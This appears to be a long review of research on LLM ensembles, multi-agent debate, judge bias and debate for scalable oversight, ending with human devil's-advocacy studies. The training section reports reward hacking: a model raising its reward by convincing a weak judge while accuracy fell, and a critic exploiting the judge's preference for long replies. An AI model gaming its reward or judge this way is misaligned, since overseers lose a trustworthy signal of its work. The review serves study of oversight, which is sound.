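| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong option | Expected if wrong options were picked at random |
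|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random picking is a weak baseline, because a tempting wrong option would attract even models with nothing in common. But some pairs shared far more errors than others. Overlap was higher among models from the same company, with the same architecture or of similar size. It was also higher among more accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for these features. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

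Some shared "errors" are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 MMLU-Pro questions that all 37 of its models had missed. All the models chose the same wrong option on one question, and 36 of them did so on six others. At least some of this agreement was due to flawed questions.

Shared errors limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but voting could not identify which one. Shared errors may not explain the whole gap between the vote and the best model, since weaker models' votes counted as much as those of stronger ones.

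### The effective number of votes

The earlier formula for three copies extends to k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. Their effective number of independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. The first five judges supplied 1.96 of these, and the other four added 0.22.

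All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 questions, and their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time. The panel's vote scored 72.0 per cent, against 71.8 for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, but a developer would have to know in advance which member was best to use it instead of the panel.

Choosing models from different families helped little in that study. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Families mattered more in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, where the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, yet the panel still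 outperformed every individual judge, so voting can help even when the effective number of votes is low.

A high number also doesn't mean that the vote is accurate. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked small open models and more recent frontier models which of two replies was better. The table gives the models' results on the same 400 pairs of replies, with accuracy in per cent.

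| Panel | Average judge's accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0 |
| All eleven | 78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5 |

The frontier models from three companies shared more of their errors than the small models did. Adding the small models to the six frontier models doubled the effective number of votes and raised the vote's accuracy by 1.5 points, but the three strongest judges were more accurate without the others. On 300 pairs about safety, the full panel of eleven was the most accurate, at 71.3 per cent compared with 68.0 per cent for the top three.

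The high correlation among frontier models partly reflects which errors remain. A model that is right 92 per cent of the time may fail mainly on questions that are unusually hard or whose answer key is wrong, and other strong models would fail on those too. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among frontier models hardly changed on the 400 pairs. But they measured difficulty by how the small models did, which may not capture what is hard for a stronger model.

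Mixing different small models seems to reduce the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges from the same Qwen model, changing only the random seed. The two judges' errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge increased the effective number of votes by only 0.11.

### How agents respond to a different model

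In *RECONCILE*, Chen, Saha and Bansal (2023) made an early case for mixing models. In one of their examples, several copies of ChatGPT begin with the same wrong answer and repeat it in every round because no copy objects. They called this an echo chamber and proposed a discussion among ChatGPT, Bard and Claude 2 instead.

Each agent in their procedure reads the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. It also reads a few human-written explanations that had led another of the models to correct a mistake on a different question. After at most three rounds, a vote weighted by confidence decides the answer. On 100 questions from StrategyQA, the mixed panel scored 79.0 per cent, while three copies of ChatGPT following the same procedure scored 72.2 per cent.

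Most of the mixed panel's improvement came during the discussion. Its vote scored 74.3 per cent at round 0, barely above Claude 2's 73.7, and 79.0 after two rounds. All three models also became more accurate individually. Chen and colleagues ran no control in which the agents reconsidered without peers, so these gains may not show that different models respond usefully to one another. The human explanations also mattered, since the mixed panel scored only 74.5 per cent without them.

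*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* reported less favourable results. It used panels of three agents drawn from GPT-4o-mini (the strongest model), Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (the weakest). The table shows how many points the vote's accuracy rose or fell over two rounds of exchange for six of the ten panels.

| Panel | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT | −0.8 | +0.8 | +0.4 |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | −2.2 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
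| Three Llama | −4.4 | −3.8 | −3.4 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | −8.0 | −8.2 | −6.8 |
| One GPT, two Llama | −1.8 | +3.0 | +4.4 |
| One of each | −1.2 | +5.6 | +3.4 |

Debate lowered accuracy even when two stronger agents outnumbered a weaker one. With two GPT agents and one Mistral, the losses were about the size of the margin of error. With two Llama agents and one Mistral, the losses were clearer, and about twice as large as with three Llama copies. Across the panels, agents switched from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when none of its peers agreed with it.

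Mixing doesn't explain all of these losses, because panels of three Llama copies lost accuracy too. Two mixed panels gained accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K. Both included a GPT agent that could correct weaker peers, but a panel of one GPT and two Mistral agents lost accuracy on all three benchmarks.

The study's method of breaking ties makes debate look worse in some panels. At round 0, the vote of one GPT and two Mistral agents scored 90.2 per cent on GSM8K, while Mistral alone solved only 34.2 per cent of the problems. Even if the two Mistral agents never solved the same problem, at least one of them would be right on only about 68 per cent. Most of the three-way ties must therefore have gone to the GPT agent's answer, which made the first vote nearly as accurate as GPT alone and left little room for debate to improve accuracy.

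*Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that mixed panels overturned 63.7 per cent of their wrong first majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for same-model panels, which favours mixing. But when two weak models outvote a strong one, the dissenter is more likely to be right and to have a good argument than when one copy disagrees with two others. The higher rate may therefore reflect who was in the minority rather than majorities being more responsive to dissent. Different models can also converge as quickly as copies do. Shu's panel of seven was nearly unanimous after one exchange.

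### Policy questions with no right answer

Quick agreement on a policy question can hide a conflict of values. Sela (2026), in *Preserving Disagreement*, tested whether mixing models keeps such conflicts visible. Three agents argued for one policy option each. Seven evaluators, told to favour values such as security, simplicity or performance, then read the whole debate and ranked the options without seeing one another's rankings. In the same-model condition, every agent ran Mistral-7B. In the mixed condition, each evaluator ran a different model with roughly 7 to 12 billion parameters.

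Sela's measure of concentration is 100 per cent when all seven evaluators rank the same option first, and 14.3 per cent when their first choices split 3–2–2. The results below are converted into votes.

| Question | Concentration: same model | Concentration: mixed | Average votes for the top option |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to balance child safety with keeping families together | 70.9% | 46.1% | 5.6, falling to 4.5 |
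| How to make housing affordable | 46.0% | 22.9% | 4.5, falling to 3.4 |

The extra disagreement affected the outcome more when no option was clearly stronger. In the child-welfare question, one option offered families much more support than the others, and it won all 25 same-model runs and 32 of the 35 mixed ones. The housing options were more evenly matched. Public housing won 23 of 25 same-model runs, but in the mixed runs rent control won 15, public housing 12 and deregulation 3, with five ties.

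Sela argues that copies agree partly because they lean towards the same values, and that mixing different models reduces this agreement when no fact settles the question. When there is a right answer, or one option is plainly more attractive, different models have a common reason to converge.

The evaluators in this test never exchanged views, so the test shows that mixing models changed their separate judgments, but not that it helped them resist one another's influence. In an earlier version of the system, the evaluators read one another's critiques. They tended to switch to whichever option nobody had criticised, and agreement increased. Sela then showed each evaluator only the critique from a perspective opposed to its own, but even one counter-argument was often enough to make a small model change its position.

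The comparison is also limited because Sela used only one model for the same-model runs, and another might have produced more varied rankings. In addition, Sela assigned each model to the role that suited it best in a preliminary test, so the mixed panels had models better matched to their roles as well as more variety. More disagreement also doesn't necessarily mean that the evaluators followed their assigned values more faithfully. A frontier model rated how well the mixed evaluators' reasoning reflected their values, and the averages ranged from about 0.6 to above 0.9 out of 1, but Sela reports no such ratings for the same-model runs.

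### Variety or a better model?

A mixed panel may do well simply because it contains a better model. Suppose that three agents vote on questions with two answers, that each is right 60 per cent of the time, and that their errors are independent. Their majority vote is right 64.8 per cent of the time. If a model that is right 90 per cent of the time replaces one of them, and the errors are still independent, the vote is right 79.2 per cent of the time. The whole gain comes from the new model's accuracy rather than from variety, because the errors were already independent before the change. The new model alone would be right more often than the mixed panel, 90 per cent of the time compared with 79.2.

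The comparison of 79.0 and 72.2 per cent in *RECONCILE* has this problem, because ChatGPT was the weakest of the three models on StrategyQA. It scored 67.3 per cent alone, against 69.3 for Bard and 73.7 for Claude 2. A test on questions about dates is stronger evidence for mixing. The mixed panel scored 86.7 per cent on it without any human explanations, compared with 78.7 for Claude 2 alone and 75.3 for three copies of Claude 2 in an ordinary debate. But the ordinary debate did not use the confidence-weighted vote, and Chen and colleagues did not test a vote over repeated answers from Claude 2.

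Comparing a mixture with the average of its members doesn't solve the problem, because a mixture can beat that average and still lose to the better model. If two models score 60 and 80, for example, a mixture that scores 75 does both. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), which argues for mixing, tested debates in which each agent ran either GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. For two debate methods, the mixed version beat the average of the two same-model versions by 6.4 and 8.2 per cent. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) compared mixtures with both the worst and the best same-model panels, and most mixtures scored between the two. Yao and colleagues' pairings fit this pattern, since a Qwen and a Llama agent without assigned personalities did worse on common-sense questions than two Qwen agents.

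A similar dispute concerns systems that combine answers without debate. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which several models answer in layers, and each model reads every answer from the layer before. A system built only from open models scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of replies to instructions, compared with 57.5 per cent for GPT-4 Omni. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) replaced the different models with repeated samples from one strong model, which did better than mixing on many benchmarks, particularly when the models in the mixture varied in quality. The paper also identifies situations in which mixing can help.

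*Beyond Symmetric Agents* controlled for the members' ability differently. It formed 80 teams of three small models and compared each team's three-round debate with a vote over nine separate answers from the same three models, so both methods used nine replies. Averaged over four test sets, debate scored 88.4 per cent and the vote 89.4. Debate won in only 83 of the 320 comparisons, and the median difference was zero. Accuracy rose with the members' ability but not with variety alone. These mixed teams gained nothing from debate beyond what a vote would have given them. The paper's test doesn't compare a mixed vote with a vote by copies of the best member.

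### When mixing is worth trying, and how to test it

Mixing makes most sense when several models are about equally good, their errors differ, and the developer cannot tell in advance which will do best on a given question. There is also a theoretical argument for it. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) proves that messages between agents cannot add information about the answer if no agent has evidence that the others lack, as is the case for copies that read the same prompt. The proof concerns evidence supplied to the agents, but a fact that only one model has learned could have a similar effect.

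When one model is clearly better than the rest, a mixture gives votes to weaker agents and may expose the best one to bad arguments. The natural alternative is to sample the best model several times. Its copies will share mistakes, but strong models from different companies do too, and each copy is at least as accurate as any member of the mixture. The choice depends on whether mixing removes more errors than the weaker members add.

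A fair test has to separate these effects. A developer could run six conditions on the same questions, giving each the same budget:

- a vote over separate answers from the best model, which the developer has chosen using other questions
- a vote over separate answers from the mixed panel
- a debate in the mixed panel
- revision without peers by the same mixed panel
- a debate among copies of the best model
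- revision without peers by the same copies.

Comparing the two votes shows whether mixing improves the starting answers. Comparing each debate with its own no-peer control shows what the peers contributed. If peers add 3 points in the mixed panel and 1 point among the copies, the 2-point difference is evidence that mixing improves the exchange. That difference could also come from having a stronger peer to learn from, so the test is cleanest when the models are about equally accurate on their own. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026) uses a simple design that could be adapted for this test. It starts with a same-model panel, such as three copies of GPT-4.1, and replaces one copy with a different model.

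Equal budgets require more than an equal number of replies, because agents in a debate also read one another's answers. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates how many separate answers would use the same number of tokens as a debate. With K agents and T rounds, counting the first answers as a round, the number is

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r,

where r is the reply's share of the tokens in a single answer, counting both prompt and reply. If prompts and replies are equally long, r is one half, and three agents that answer once and revise twice use as many tokens as 15 separate answers. A vote of nine would then be too small a baseline to prove that debate is better. But if the vote of nine already does as well as the debate, as it did for the mixed teams in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, a larger budget for the vote is not needed to rule out a gain over voting.

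Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 comparisons in nine studies in which a multi-agent system beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared or reversed when the single model was allowed several samples.

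## Judges, verifiers and other arbiters

In most of the panels described so far, the agents' votes decide the answer. A developer can instead let an arbiter make the final decision, hoping it will overrule a wrong majority or at least stop the system from acting on one. Four arrangements are common.

| Arbiter | What it brings in | What it can overturn | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the debaters' model | One more reading of the arguments | Any decision | It tends to accept the same mistakes as the debaters. |
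| A different model | Different training, and perhaps more ability | Any decision | Different models share many errors, and the judge may be weaker than the debaters. |
| An outside check, such as running code | Evidence that doesn't depend on a model's opinion | Any decision, or only the closest ones if it counts as one vote | It may cover only part of the problem, and many questions have no such check. |
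| A rule for withholding decisions | The panel's record on questions with known answers | Nothing, but it can pass a question to a person | It withholds right answers too, and misses confident errors. |

### Judges that prefer familiar answers

A judge that runs the same model as a debater may favour that debater's answers. This is hard to measure, because a model that ranks its own answers first may have written the best ones. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each answered 620 medical questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and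 all eight judges showed this preference.

Labelling each answer with its author slightly weakened the preference, by 0.09 places, so recognising a name does not fully explain it. The judges may have been applying the same standards they use when writing. A model that favours thoroughness will tend to write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly. The preference was about half as large (0.53 to 0.62 places) for transcripts of consultations with a simulated patient.

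Judges can also favour models related to them. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of older open models compare pairs of answers, with no model judging its own. Each family's answers got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from judges in that family than from other judges. The difference was 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing how much judges supported their own family's answers and other families' answers would have been misleading, because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. By that measure, Qwen judges favoured Qwen answers by 16 points, while Yi judges showed no such lead for Yi.

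Familiarity may explain much of this. The judges assigned each token of a same-family answer about twice the probability, on average, of a token in another family's answer. Adjusting for that difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 per cent, although this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity is the cause. Answer order affected these judges more than family did, and swapping it changed the winner in 55.4 per cent of comparisons. Not every judge favours models from its own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen judge was slightly harsher than other judges on a smaller Qwen model, while Gemma and Llama judges slightly favoured models from their own families.

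These preferences matter most when the judge is related to some of the debaters but not others. If the judge and all the debaters are copies of one model, the preferences give no debater an advantage. The judge could still favour the argument most typical of the model, which is probably the one most of the debaters gave. It is also likely to miss a mistake that all the debaters missed.

### When a judge should overturn a majority

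*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a judge could recover correct answers that had been outvoted. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debated 1,754 questions from six test sets for two rounds. They finished split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone dissenter was right on 175 of these. The majority vote scored 74.3 per cent overall. An arbiter that always picked the right side would have scored 84.3 per cent.

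GPT-4o then read each full debate and decided whether to overturn the majority. The researchers compared GPT-4o's decisions with those of a "gate", a small statistical model they trained on debates with known answers. The gate used 22 features of a debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the dissenter raised new arguments.

| Arbiter | Right reversals | Wrong reversals | Share right | Change in accuracy, in points |
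|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the dissenter | 175 | 511 | 25.5% | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | 42.7% | −1.37 |
| Trained gate | 39 | 9 | 81.2% | +1.71 |

GPT-4o had some ability to spot a correct dissenter. It overturned the majority in 40 per cent of the cases where the dissenter was right and 18 per cent of the others, a ratio of about 2.2. But cases where the dissenter was not right were 2.9 times as common, so GPT-4o needed a ratio of at least 2.9 to avoid doing more harm than good. The gate reached a ratio of about 13 by acting rarely, so it recovered only 22 per cent of the right answers that had been outvoted.

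He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to blind spots it shares with the debaters. That is plausible, but they did not compare GPT-4o with a judge whose errors overlapped less with the debaters'. Much of the difference between the gate and GPT-4o could come from a limit on the gate. The researchers set its threshold for each test set so that it overturned at most 5 per cent of correct majorities, whereas GPT-4o had no such limit. They also chose those thresholds using the same predictions they then scored, which inflates the gate's results. With one threshold for all six sets, the gate's best gain was 1.08 points.

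The gate still relies partly on model opinions, because GPT-4o supplied eight of its 22 features. Without those features, it still made 32 correct reversals and 7 wrong ones. A more basic limit is that it acts only on split votes, so it can't correct a unanimous mistake.

### Replacing one vote with a test result

Running a program gives evidence that doesn't depend on how convincing the code looks. Shu used such a check with the panel of seven models that judged whether programs were correct. The full set of tests defined the right verdict, and the check ran a fixed fifth of them. Shu replaced each judge's vote in turn with the check's result and counted how often the panel's decision changed, which made 2,037 trials per round (291 programs times seven judges).

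Before the debate, replacing one vote changed the decision in eight trials, each time from wrong to right. After one, two or three rounds of debate, it changed no decisions. The eight corrections came from only two programs. Both programs had received the wrong verdict by four votes to three, and replacing any one of the four wrong votes reversed the result.

A short proof shows why a single replaced vote matters only when the margin is one:

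- Suppose that s of k votes say "correct", where k is odd. Replacing one vote changes s by at most 1.
- The majority changes only if s moves between (k − 1)/2 and (k + 1)/2, so the two sides must have differed by exactly one vote.

Ten of the 291 programs had a one-vote margin before the debate, two had one after the first round, and none did after that. The check was as good as before, but almost no votes were still close enough for it to change the result. A developer who wants a test result to count as one vote should therefore add it at round 0, before any request to reconsider, because reconsidering without seeing peers' answers produced most of the rise in unanimity in Shu's panel.

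The benefit of checking early is less certain than the loss from checking late. Of the 600 programs, 98 had a one-vote margin at round 0. The replacement raised accuracy on those by 5.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from −1.1 to 12.6, which includes zero.

A developer can also let the check overrule the whole panel, which removes the one-vote limit. When Shu allowed this only for close votes, the check corrected two programs before the debate and had nothing to act on after it. When the check could overrule any vote after the debate, only a third of its reversals were right. The wrong reversals must have come from programs that passed the check, because a program that fails any test is wrong by the study's definition. A safer rule would let a failed test overrule the panel at any time and treat a pass as weak evidence. Disagreement at round 0 would still help a developer decide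 where to add more tests.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists automatically verifiable proofs, numerical solutions and code tests as signals that developers can use in training. A proof checker is stronger than a partial set of tests because it covers every case of the formal statement it checks. A person or model still has to judge whether that statement matches the question someone meant to ask.

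### Acting only when one answer remains

When no outside check exists, a system can decline to act on an answer that looks unreliable. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, use conformal prediction, a statistical method that produces a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. Their panel consisted of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B.

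1. Each agent states a probability for every option, and the program averages them.
2. On calibration questions with known answers, the program records the average probability that the panel gave the right option. It sets a cutoff that about 95 per cent of these right options reach.
3. For a new question, the program keeps every option that reaches the cutoff.
4. If one option remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person chooses among them, and if none remains, a person reviews the whole question.

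With 99 calibration questions, the cutoff is the 95th highest of the 99 recorded probabilities. If the new question is of the same kind, the probability the agents give its right option is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore reaches the cutoff at least 95 per cent of the time, however inaccurate the agents' confidence is.

The method can flag a unanimous answer because agents that choose the same option may still give some probability to other options. In law, the panel often gave the right option almost no probability, so the cutoff after the last round was only 0.3 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in mathematics. The system could therefore act on a law question only if the agents gave almost no probability to every other option.

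The table shows how often the method withheld unanimous answers after three rounds of exchange on MMLU-Pro, for four of the eight subjects and for all eight together.

| Subject | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% of 162 | 95.9% of 344 |
| Engineering | 88.0% of 83 | 41.1% of 375 |
| Physics | 70.7% of 58 | 8.4% of 570 |
| Mathematics | 11.4% of 35 | 0.6% of 631 |
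| All eight subjects | 81.9% of 586 | 31.9% of 3,434 |

Across all subjects, about 14.6 per cent of unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4.3 per cent of those the method did not withhold. The method withheld about 2.3 right answers for every wrong one. In law it withheld nearly everything, and in mathematics it let most of the unanimous errors through.

A much simpler rule, acting only when the top option's average probability was at least 95 per cent, did about as well. It withheld 79.4 per cent of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8 per cent of the right ones. The conformal method also gives the reviewer a list of plausible options and comes with a guarantee. The guarantee covers how often the list contains the right answer, averaged over all questions, not how often the system is right when it acts. On law questions, the list contained the right answer 96.4 per cent of the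 time but included an average of 6.9 of the ten options. The guarantee requires new questions to resemble the calibration questions, and it doesn't cover a system that stops debating as soon as one option remains.

Wang and colleagues tested panels of different models. Copies of one model that share a misconception, however, might all give the right answer a very low probability. Calibration would then lower the cutoff, and the system would have to withhold more of the answers it got right.

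### Two copies before a weaker judge

Debate for supervision is meant to help a judge reach the right decision even if the judge knows less than the debaters. Typically, the developer assigns two copies of a strong model opposite answers to argue for. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single copy argues for one answer, right or wrong.

Two studies from 2024 shaped later work. Khan and colleagues found that debate helped judges who could not see a text that the debaters could read. Later that year, Kenton and colleagues gave the judge the same information as the debaters in mathematics, coding and logic, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises work from this period as showing that judges do worse under consultancy when the consultant has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This form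 of consultancy is a weak baseline, since a real adviser would normally argue for the answer it thinks is right.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed the assigned sides from debate. One copy proposed a solution to a programming problem or visual puzzle, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In three of five pairings of debater and judge, debate raised the judge's score, which gives equal weight to identifying right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. The other two pairings showed no clear gain.

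Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but this explanation fits the transcripts, where useful critics offered something the judge could check, such as an input that made a program fail. Later rebuttals brought no measurable gain, so a developer could stop after one critique.

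Human judges may benefit more from debate than weak models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true and a false statement about a little-known technology. The researchers arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about it. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate, but fell slightly, from 51.3 to 48.8, among those who questioned a consultant. The debate group started below chance, so random guessing would have produced about half of its gain.

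Results for model judges without an assigned belief were mixed. After debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that drop could be due to chance.

Copies of one model conform as judges, as they do as debaters. Carro and colleagues gave some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 a true general belief about the topic and others a false one, then had them discuss the debate in panels of three. When the copies had to reach a consensus, the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. When no consensus was required, judges who were alone in their panel in having the right answer gave it up 25.8 per cent of the time, while those alone in having the wrong answer corrected it 17.7 per cent of the time. Discussion raised judges' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent in panels of seven that mixed different models. Those panels also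 had stronger members and varied personas, so mixing models may not fully explain the improvement.

### Training the debaters

The original proposal used debate mainly for training, which can reward debaters for exploiting the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. When the model only had to convince the judge, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit errors in the reward instead of doing the task.

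In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 when an answer key supplied the reward. Accuracy also stayed near its peak as training continued, which matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

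The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long replies. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but could cut off a useful explanation.

Such training may fail even when the debate's rules have mathematical guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives rules with worst-case guarantees for a class of sufficiently stable problems, but these guarantees concern the debaters' best strategies, which training may not find. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained agents in a related game between a prover and an estimator. The agents settled on strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

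### What debaters with different knowledge can add

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, derives a formula for how much a second debater can add. The theory represents what each model knows as a set of directions in a space and scores an answer by how far it extends in a preferred direction. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let η be the value of what only the other model knows. The two kinds of knowledge lie at right angles, so they combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. The gain from debate is

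√(K² + η²) − K.

If K is 0.8, an η of 0.1 adds only 0.006, while an η of 0.6 adds 0.2. Slightly different models therefore gain almost nothing from debating, and identical copies, which have an η of zero, gain nothing. Irving and colleagues had suggested using the same weights for both debaters to keep them evenly matched, but Young points out that this removes the advantage of debate. Pairing models with different specialist training, such as in medicine and law, is more promising.

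This seems to conflict with the gains that Elasky's and Kenton's groups found with copies, but the theory compares the best answers that one or two models could produce, and it assumes a judge that scores every answer perfectly. In those experiments the judge was weak, and a critic helped by telling it something it had missed. Copies can do that even if they have nothing to teach each other. For supervision, the gap in knowledge between the debaters and the judge may matter more than the gap between the debaters. The 2024 result with a hidden text fits this explanation. The theory, for which Young offers no experiments, also assumes that each debater finds its best arguments, whereas a real copy may overlook a point that another copy raises.

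Even debaters that know different things may not share what they know if the reward for winning is too large. Suppose an answer that combines both debaters' knowledge scores 1, and the best answer they reach by each arguing its own side scores 0.7. Both debaters receive the answer's score, and each gets a bonus for arguing its own side. In Young's model, they cooperate only if the bonus is below 0.3, the amount that combining their knowledge adds to the score. If the bonus is larger, they withhold what they know and don't reach the better answer.

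*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) also finds that opposed debaters can do worse than cooperating ones, and that unreliable feedback from the judge can badly impair learning from debate. Cooperation also did better in an experiment by Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026). In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, they told models to identify exactly where they disagreed and examine the evidence together. Non-expert judges reached 62.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 49.2 per cent after a standard debate with fixed sides.

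## Institutional devil's advocacy compared with its versions among copies

Institutions assigned people to disagree long before developers assigned agents to do it. In 1587 the Catholic Church created a post for arguing against candidates for sainthood. The holder's formal title was promoter of the faith, but people called him the devil's advocate. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), an article by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth in *Spirituality & Health*, says the advocate looked for everything negative about a candidate and might argue, for example, that all the reported miracles were frauds. He put his objections in writing, and the candidate's supporters had to answer them before the case could go further. A case could take decades or centuries, and the advocate was only one of several checks.

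The Church dropped the traditional post in 1983, when it simplified the procedure. It later invited a real critic, the writer Christopher Hitchens, to argue against Mother Teresa, whom he had called a fraud. Church officials heard his argument and decided it was irrelevant.

Israel's military intelligence service set up a review office after the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria attacked although the service had judged war unlikely. The office's staff read the same intelligence as the analysts and write papers against the prevailing assessment. They can send these straight to the head of the service, so the analysts they criticise cannot block the papers. But the office has no power to stop a decision.

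In 1964 and 1965, George Ball, second in command at the US State Department, argued against sending more American troops to Vietnam. He had no formal right to a reply. James Thomson, a former White House aide, wrote in 1968 that officials turned Ball into their in-house devil's advocate. This let Ball feel he had spoken up and the others feel they had heard the case against the war, while the escalation went on. Ball meant what he said, but treating his dissent as a role made it easier to set aside.

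These cases suggest four features that could make such a post work.

- **Separate evidence.** The dissenter can examine the evidence directly, without relying on a summary from the people who favour the decision.
- **Protection.** Objecting is the dissenter's job, so nobody can punish it as disloyalty.
- **A duty to answer.** Those who favour the decision have to respond to each objection.
- **Power to delay.** The decision has to wait until they have done so.

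The Church's advocate had all four to some degree, the Israeli office has the first two, and Ball had little beyond his rank. Ellerman, a researcher at the University of Ljubljana, compares the Church's practice with secular rules that also delay a decision. A judge must not send a case to the jury until both sides have argued it, and a patient should not have surgery before getting a second opinion.

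### Sincere and role-played dissent in people

Historical cases cannot show whether dissent improved a decision, because nobody knows what the same people would have decided without it. In 1998, Nemeth and three graduate students at Berkeley began an experiment to test the effect of dissent. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on one of eight compensation bands, the lowest being "$1 to $75,000" and the highest "over $525,000". Earlier tests had shown that people would favour a low award.

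Each participant read messages that seemed to come from three other people but came from a program. Two of the three always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or made the same arguments because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original view than the sincere dissenter's group did. The role-played objection seems to have led people to rehearse their reasons for that view. However, the experiment didn't measure the quality of the award, so it doesn't show that either kind of dissent led to a better decision.

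*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a more believable devil's advocate would do better. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, while an accomplice typed the same scripted objections in every condition. The conditions differed only in what the group knew about the accomplice.

| Did the experimenter ask for the objections? | What the group knew about the dissenter's own view |
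|---|---|
| No | She believed what she argued |
| Yes | Unknown |
| Yes | She believed the opposite |
| Yes | She believed what she argued |

Participants then proposed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter proposed more solutions, and more creative ones, than those in the other conditions. The three versions of the devil's advocate did not differ measurably. In the first and last rows, the dissenter typed the same words and the group knew that she believed them, but the benefit disappeared when the experimenter had asked her to play the part. Something similar happened to Ball. Nemeth argues that people engage differently with someone playing a role because they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

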